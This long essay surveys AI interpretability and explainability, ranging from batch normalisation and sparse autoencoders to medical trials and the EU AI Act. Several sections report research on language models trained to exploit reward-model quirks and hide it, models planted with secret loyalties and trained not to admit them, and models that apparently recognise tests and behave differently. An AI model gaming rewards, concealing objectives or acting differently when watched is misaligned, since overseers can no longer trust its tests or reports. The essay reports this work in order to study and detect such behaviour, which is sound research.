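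The cause came out within days. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Benjamin Recht wrote that the new rounding had turned one setting of the training algorithm from 0.999 into 1, so the computer kept dividing by zero. They accepted that this was an ordinary software bug. Finding it required knowing what the setting did, but not a theory of neural networks.

Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He compared Rahimi to someone who criticises James Watt for not being Carnot. He also wrote that researchers who use only methods they can prove things about are like a man who looks for his car keys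 under a street light although he lost them elsewhere.

LeCun's history is close to Taleb's, and Mokyr's qualification applies to it, since the steam engine depended on earlier discoveries about air pressure. His better evidence comes from his own field, where researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years, partly because the loss functions are not convex and so nobody could prove that training would succeed. The networks worked anyway. But this evidence is about discovery, where a failed network wastes some computing time. A hospital can't use it to decide whether to rely on a network that has already passed its tests.

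Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and denied that he wanted mathematics for its own sake. He asked for simple experiments and theorems so that newcomers could learn what experienced researchers knew by intuition.

### Batch normalisation

Rahimi's talk also covered batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 and which most developers of deep networks soon adopted. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalisation computes

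x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, and then y = γx̂ + β,

where x is the unit's output for one example, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its outputs over the batch, and γ and β are parameters that training adjusts. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples, μ is 5, σ is about 2.24, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Networks with this step train faster and more stably.

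Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to reducing "internal covariate shift". When training adjusts the early layers, their outputs change, so the later layers have to keep adapting to new inputs. Normalising those inputs was supposed to keep them steady.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps training by steadying the inputs to each layer. They trained one network without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with it plus random noise after every normalised layer. The noise's mean and spread changed at each step, so the later layers' inputs were less steady than in the network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. When they added the same noise to the plain network, it didn't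 train at all.

They also measured how much the best direction for adjusting each layer changed when the earlier layers were adjusted. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. They suggested that batch normalisation helps by making the loss change more smoothly, so the training algorithm can reliably take larger steps. Three other ways of normalising gave similar benefits, although they made the layers' inputs less steady than they were without normalisation.

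Later work has disputed parts of the new account too. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, gave a counterexample to the 2018 paper's claim about the starting point of training. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) offers another theory, that several normalising layers together limit how complicated a function the network can learn. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the original explanation, although *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, says that it seems not to be valid.

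So for years developers used a method that worked, even though their explanation for it was probably wrong, much as people once drained swamps to get rid of bad air. This did little harm because they could see within hours whether a network was training well.

Knowing what batch normalisation does, without knowing why it speeds up training, was enough to make networks more robust. After training, a network normally uses values of μ and σ stored from the training data, and these can be wrong for foggy or blurred photographs. In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues recalculated them from the new photographs. On a standard test with corrupted images, this cut a common network's error score from 76.7 to 62.2, where 100 is the score of an older reference network.

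### Finding features and tracing their effects

Interpretability researchers mostly study finished networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recounts that early work on image networks found units that responded to recognisable things such as cars. Researchers could see that the car unit drew on units that detected wheels in the lower part of the picture. In language models, however, most units seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

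Researchers therefore tried to separate the concepts with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of a layer's outputs, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x′ = Vf + c,

and its training minimises |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term rewards it for rebuilding x accurately. The second penalises it for using many entries of f at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The list f can have millions of entries, but only a few are above zero for any one word. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry, which they call a feature, and try to name what those texts have in common. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

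The examples that activate a feature show only what it correlates with, so researchers also change the feature's strength and observe how the model's output changes. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can follow several steps of a computation by tracing how features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But their method gave satisfying insight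 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How much should safety depend on it?

Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability was urgent because behaviour is poor evidence about a system that might deceive people. He compared talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something like a medical scan that would probably find a wide range of faults. He expected it within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful systems would arrive first. Anthropic's nearer goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

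Amodei also called people's ignorance of how their own AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That seems overstated. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares AI to early steam engines, and Domagk's drug Prontosil is another example of a technology that people used before they understood how it worked. But part of Amodei's argument still holds, because some language models recognise tests and may behave differently during them, which was not a concern with steam engines.

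Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 that critics of behavioural tests had not held interpretability to the same standard. He no longer thought interpretability was the most likely route to highly reliable safeguards. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Besides its clean structure, a model seems to contain many minor, odd rules and partly learned patterns. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers could not interpret them with these tools.

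Nanda still wanted the research to continue, as one layer of protection among several. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a check of their internals misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. If every deceptive model that passes the behavioural test also passes the internal check, 20% get past both and the second check adds nothing. The extra layer therefore helps only if it fails in different cases from the first, as with the engineers' barriers. A defender of Amodei's view could answer that 6% is far too high if one deceptive model could do irreversible harm. Nanda would agree, but he doubted that any existing method could do much better.

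Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), objecting to attempts to explain a model through its individual parts and their connections. Meteorologists don't predict weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person neuron by neuron. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An explanation that short must leave out the model's behaviour in unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

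Hendrycks and Hiscott cite several disappointing attempts to explain neural networks. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the network's layers with random ones. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one task in a large model, and those units explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many units at once, and to use those patterns to make a model more honest or harder to attack.

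The argument from compression is convincing against attempts to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but less so against attempts to explain one thing about it. A developer who asks whether a network relies on the grass behind a cow to recognise the cow can use an explanation that omits everything else the network does. Meteorologists also use mechanisms in their forecasts, namely the physics of air and heat. The choice of scale is a practical matter, best settled by looking at cases in which an explanation did or did not change what people did.

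### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 on the scale that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, where guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

One of the other models consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule was accurate for the hospitals in the data, because they usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered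 their risk.

The neural network had probably learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. They used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues published a way to avoid much of that sacrifice. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, to train a model of the form

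score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts,

where a higher score means a higher risk of death. Each f is a curve or a pair of bars that a doctor can look at on a page. The model scored 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a method whose predictions are much harder to read. The asthma effect was visible again, and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. A doctor who saw such a term could remove it or redraw it.

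Explanation clearly changed the outcome here. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule was correct for those patients. Someone could have found it in the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes for the same patient and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to test asthma. With the readable model, people could see the rule without guessing where to look, though they needed some medical knowledge to recognize it as a problem.

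### Searching for a planted flaw

Large language models have no such list of curves. Researchers have tested whether interpretability helps with these models by planting flaws in them and asking other people to find the flaws.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One document, for example, said that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew only that something was wrong had three days to find the problem.

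Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the internals, so the exercise doesn't show how much each one helped. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with less access.

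Interpretability helped less in a larger comparison. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 language models, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that read the models' internals helped, but the agent succeeded most often with tools that only exchanged messages with the model, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools did well when the researchers tested them on their own but didn't improve the agent's results.

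Both experiments used planted flaws, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Anthropic has also looked for problems that nobody planted, using a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences. *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of the work, describes safety tests of two Claude models in which these sentences suggested that the models recognised tests more often than their replies showed. Testers who know this can give a good result less weight, but doing so is safe only if the sentences translate the numbers accurately, which is hard to check.

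### Features against simple probes

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a direct test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. The task was to detect harmful intent in what users typed. The team compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

from a layer's outputs x and flags the request if the score is high enough. The weights come from fitting the probe to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, so nobody has to say what any of the x values mean.

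The team trained both kinds of detector on some sets of requests and tested them on others, including attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used the single best feature could not fit even the training examples well. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of that gap. The team then moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders.

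This counts more against explaining a network than against looking inside it. The probe also reads the network's internals, but like the householder with the thermostat, it relies on correlations without an explanation for them. That may be enough for a safeguard that must check millions of messages using little compute.

The comparison also favoured the probe because the team already knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. The pneumonia project had no cases labelled "misleading because of intensive care". A list of readable features might be most useful for finding possible faults that nobody has thought of. A simple probe or an ordinary test could then check for them.

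### Reading single neurons again

Because of superposition, many researchers concluded that they could not understand a network one neuron at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in part of a language model can account for the model's behaviour with as few components as an autoencoder's features. This let them trace computations through the neurons without training a second network.

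In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had been readable all along and that researchers had misread the main evidence against this. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

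Cammarata had helped to spread the older view. In the new account, a neuron's meaning grows in related steps. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also found that almost no neurons in the last layer of the old image network were readable, but that 99% to 100% were readable after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

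The figures for language models are striking, but it is hard to compare them with earlier ones:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose written explanation predicted their activity well | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons judged to have one main meaning | About 70% of a random 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neurons judged to have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately | About 90% |

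With a random sample of 500, chance would move the 70% by only about 4 points either way. The difference between the 2023 and 2026 figures comes mostly from a change in the question. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had one AI system write an explanation of each neuron and another use it to predict when the neuron would be active. The 1.7% are the neurons for which these predictions scored above 0.7, meaning they captured about half of the variation in the neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, but calls the work an important update.

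Other researchers disagree about how much it matters. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found it interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

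Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, just as a list of what every employee in a company does can be complete without explaining how the company makes decisions. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons to check. Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. That is plausible, and researchers can test it by predicting what a network will do in cases they haven't tried. The essay is, by its own description, a working hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that reading neurons this way finds a dangerous fault that other methods miss.

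### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Showing that a network contains something is much easier than showing that it doesn't. One clear trace of a rule about asthma proves that the rule exists. To prove that a model has no hidden objective, a researcher must also show that there isn't one in any of the parts nobody has examined.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Researchers examine 90% of its parts and find nothing. If the objective was equally likely to be in any part, and they would have recognised it, the chance that the model has one falls to

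(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

But parts go unexplained because they are strange or rarely active, and a hidden objective might be both. If there was an even chance that it lay in the unexplained 10%, the figure would fall only to about 5%. If it depended on a combination of parts that each looked harmless, examining them one at a time might not lower the figure at all. We can't infer much about safety from the percentage of readable neurons without some idea of where the dangerous part would be.

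As *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out, even an enormous catalogue of features fully describes a model only if the model's whole computation consists of such features, and this is an assumption. In 2024 OpenAI researchers tested how much a catalogue leaves out by training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replacing the original numbers in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features had evidently missed something important.

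If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could delete the rest, along with any hidden objective it contained, and run only the part they understood. They would then be using the explanation to build a model rather than only to describe one, and this would remove a hazard much as replacing a flammable liquid does. The method would fail if a feature labelled "polite refusal" also carried information not covered by its label, and no one has come close to explaining that much of a large language model.

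In Caruana's pneumonia model, it is easy to check whether asthma ever lowers a patient's predicted risk, because asthma affects the prediction only through one curve and any pairwise terms that include it. The explanation is complete because it is the model itself, but it covers only what the model does with the 46 facts it receives. A doctor who deletes the asthma term still has to ask whether some other fact, such as a drug that only asthmatics take, now has the same effect.

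## Is an explanation needed before people may rely on a system?

A doctor can check the asthma curve in Caruana's pneumonia model. The patients it assesses will probably never see the curve, but they may trust the model anyway. Trust in this sense is a feeling, and it may not match how good the machine is. Relying on a system is justified when good evidence shows that it will do well enough for the purpose. A calm lift passenger and a terrified one have the same evidence that the lift is safe, so they are equally justified in riding it. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether the evidence has to include an explanation of how the system reaches its answers.

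### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain, and that medical software shouldn't always have to be explainable either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though nobody is sure why it works.

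London thinks people expect explanations because they are thinking of fields like bridge building, where engineers know most of the relevant causes and can justify each decision. Medical theories are much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscle beneath it. They believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

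London would therefore treat a diagnostic program much like a drug. Its makers should specify its exact task, test it on data from varied places, compare it with current practice in a trial and keep checking it afterwards. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some benefit in return for the extra errors.

London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. He thinks the rule predicted correctly, and the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. He adds that a readable rule can mislead people, because they may take a correlation for a cause. This is a good diagnosis of the error, but researchers noticed the error by reading a rule. London's remedy of limiting a program to questions its data can answer also works only if somebody has already thought about how treatment affected the data.

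### Reliable processes

London's argument is about medicine, but reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, supports a more general version. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing it is raining without knowing how the retina works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied the idea to computer simulations. They named four sources of reliability: checks on the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

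In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this to machine learning. He counts an algorithm as reliable if it would give mostly true answers over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but not the same thing. He compares an algorithm to a microscope, which people rely on because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

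Durán thinks accuracy is not enough, and his main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they gave the photographs random labels and retrained it, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that the original network had found a real difference between the two groups. Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing from a person's face that they are a criminal, however high the score. He also thinks explaining the network would not help, since the explanation would only list the facial measurements behind each answer.

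The second claim is doubtful. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, and the curve of the mouth was one of the features that separated the groups. An explanation that pointed to the mouth would have strongly suggested to critics that the network was detecting facial expressions.

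Reliabilists also have to say which process they mean, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested did worse on X-rays from Indiana than on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data. A patient in Indiana could regard her result as coming from the network, from the network in Indiana, or from the network on Indiana patients over 80, and these may differ in reliability. Choosing sensibly among them requires some idea of which differences between patients affect reliability.

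### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not have to rely on opaque models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build models people can read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

LIME, a common program for explaining opaque models, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single case. If the opaque model diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as reasons for the diagnosis and a lack of fatigue as a reason against it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the opaque model and nobody would need the original. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a program that bases its decisions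 on race but makes LIME report harmless reasons.

Rudin's best evidence is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. For example, researchers found a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. COMPAS takes more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision.

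In the same work, Rudin criticises Google for replacing the US government's air quality index with a company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires. She reports that the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when official models rated it as dangerous. The case supports her warning about secrecy, but people found the error by comparing the two ratings, without needing an explanation of the model.

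Her argument is strongest for tables of facts, such as the pneumonia records. An X-ray consists of thousands of brightness values, and a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each. More importantly, she assumes that people who can read a model's reasoning will recognise when it is wrong. But doctors once read the reasoning behind a treatment, found it convincing, and were badly mistaken.

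### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the trial began in 1987, after earlier data had linked flecainide, one of the drugs it tested, to new disturbances of heart rhythm. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Researchers first gave them drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. This worked for about three quarters of the patients, and only they went on to the main trial. Researchers then randomly assigned each of them either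 the drug that had worked or a placebo.

The researchers soon stopped the use of flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, because too many patients were dying. Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* and Journal Watch (1991) give the results after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
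| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. All of these patients had responded to a drug as the theory required. The researchers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, on patients at higher risk, but stopped that trial early too because more people died on the drug.

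This strongly supports London's argument. The explanation was simple, plausible and partly true, since extra beats were a sign of danger and the drugs did remove them. If a program had produced the rule "give a suppressing drug to patients with many extra beats", a cardiologist who read it would probably have approved.

But the drugs also had an excellent record when people judged them by the number of extra beats. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients. Among the patients with heart recordings in week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the researchers called the drug effective. By then 9 patients on lorcainide and 1 on placebo had died, and the week-six recordings did not include them. A reliabilist who counted only the recordings would have relied on the drug as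 confidently as someone who believed the theory.

Philosophers still argue over the case, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two readings of it. Jeremy Howick takes the trial to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' money had distorted the research doctors relied on, so the case is poor evidence against reasoning from mechanisms in general. Holman's point limits what the trial proves about theories, but it does not justify using a drug without measuring deaths.

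### From the trial to the next patient

A trial shows what happened to the people in it. Doctors treat other people, so they need some reason to think the result will carry over. If patients fall into types z, then

average effect in a new group = sum over z of (effect on type z × share of type z in the group).

Suppose a drug saves 3 lives per 100 patients with clear arteries and kills 2 per 100 patients with blocked ones. In a trial where 80% of patients have clear arteries, it saves a net 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 lives per 100 patients. In a hospital where only 20% do, the net result is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, or one extra death per 100 patients. Anyone can do this calculation after learning that arteries matter, but the trial's average result doesn't show that they do, and patients differ in far too many ways to test every difference.

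Doctors faced this problem with flecainide. Guidelines extended the warning from survivors of heart attacks to people with almost any structural heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that there were no relevant data to support this extension. It also points out that few patients in the trial had been treated to restore blood flow to the heart, which was less common then. About 19% had undergone a procedure to open an artery, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery.

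A mechanism that researchers proposed after the trial helps with this question. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that an electrical signal can circle around damaged heart muscle and keep setting off beats. It can do this only if

speed of the signal × recovery time of the muscle < length of the loop,

because otherwise the signal runs into muscle that hasn't recovered. As an illustration, take a loop of 10 centimetres, a speed of 50 centimetres per second and a recovery time of 0.25 seconds. The product is 12.5 centimetres, so the signal dies out. If a drug slows it to 35 centimetres per second, the product falls to 8.75 and the signal can go on circling. Flecainide and encainide do slow the signal.

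If this account is right, the drugs are most dangerous in scarred hearts and much safer in healthy ones. Doctors still give flecainide to people with otherwise healthy hearts for rhythm problems in the upper chambers. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that six-year survival among 236 such patients was similar to that in a comparison group of 154. The comparison was not randomized, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate increase in deaths, so the case for the drug's safety rests partly on the mechanism. The mechanism is also uncertain, because Lane and Tinker mention poor blood supply and a build-up of the drug as other possible causes of the deaths.

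A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has the same difficulty if its scanners, patients or treatments differ from those in the trial.

### Do explanations help people use advice?

London's comparison of accurate and readable models leaves out the doctor who acts on the result. Suppose an opaque program makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients and a readable one makes 70. If doctors catch 10% of the opaque program's errors and 40% of the readable program's, 45 errors get through with the opaque program and 42 with the readable one. The less accurate program is then slightly safer, provided the doctors don't also overrule correct answers. Researchers can test whether explanations help people catch errors.

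On average, explanations of an AI's advice seem to help people very little. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI advice did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation to the advice made no significant difference.

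In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to judge the cause of breathing failure from descriptions of the patients. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also explained its advice by shading the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The researchers also tested biased programs, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the harm remained even though the shading should have warned clinicians that the program was relying on the wrong parts of the X-ray.

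Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with a program's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answer, whether or not it was correct. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

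Those explanations were separate from the models' actual calculations, so Rudin could reply that they aren't the kind she recommends. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the kind she does recommend in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its estimates. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting its estimates. But when the estimate was far off for an unusual flat, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the error. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

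Explanations are more helpful when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes using advice from a program. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much quicker to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also checked more carefully when being right earned them more money.

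These results count against relying on explanations to protect busy users from a system's errors, but they count less against Rudin's advice to developers. The researchers who found the asthma rule examined the model before any hospital used it, and they had much more time than a participant in a maze experiment.

### Reasons for the people affected

A person who loses a loan or a job because of a program's decision can still complain that she wasn't told why, even if the program is perfectly calibrated. If 95% of a bank's decisions are correct, an applicant still wants to know whether hers is among the other 5%. She may have repaid a debt that her file lists as unpaid, but she can't correct the file if she doesn't know that the debt affected the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, argues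 that a right to complain means little without such information.

The EU's highest court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that European data protection law entitled a woman to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind her rating. A program had rated her too great a financial risk for a phone contract, and the agency refused to explain why, partly to protect its trade secrets.

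An explanation like this need not describe the whole program. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her file had shown no unpaid debts. It can find this out by changing one entry and running the program again, without understanding how the program works internally. But the explanation must be true of the program that made the decision. If it comes from an inaccurate imitation of that program, the applicant may spend months correcting an entry that made no difference.

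The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a related argument in 2004, when he warned of a "responsibility gap" in which a learning machine does harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented, so nobody can fairly be blamed. This seems right about some individual errors. But people still choose to use the machine, and others can ask what tests they ran, what warnings they had and whether they kept a way to switch it off. A hospital that installs an untested program is at fault for that decision, even if no engineer can ever explain the output that led to a patient's death.

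### European law and medical devices

The EU's AI Act puts some of these arguments into effect. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for hiring, education and credit, but not those that run critical infrastructure. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

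European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of the Act. The current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market) |
| Explaining individual decisions under Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, human oversight and other requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
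| The same requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone the right in Article 86, and Steptoe, a law firm, notes that duties the amendment does not mention keep their original dates. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

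The postponed requirements include designing high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. People who oversee these systems must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on them too much. Given the experiments, the second requirement may be harder to meet.

Article 86 doesn't cover AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Regulators judge devices mainly on evidence that they are safe and perform as intended. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. In the main trial, among 819 patients with fully analysable results, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The makers of IDx-DR had built it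 from separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, but the trial would have been equally strong evidence without them.

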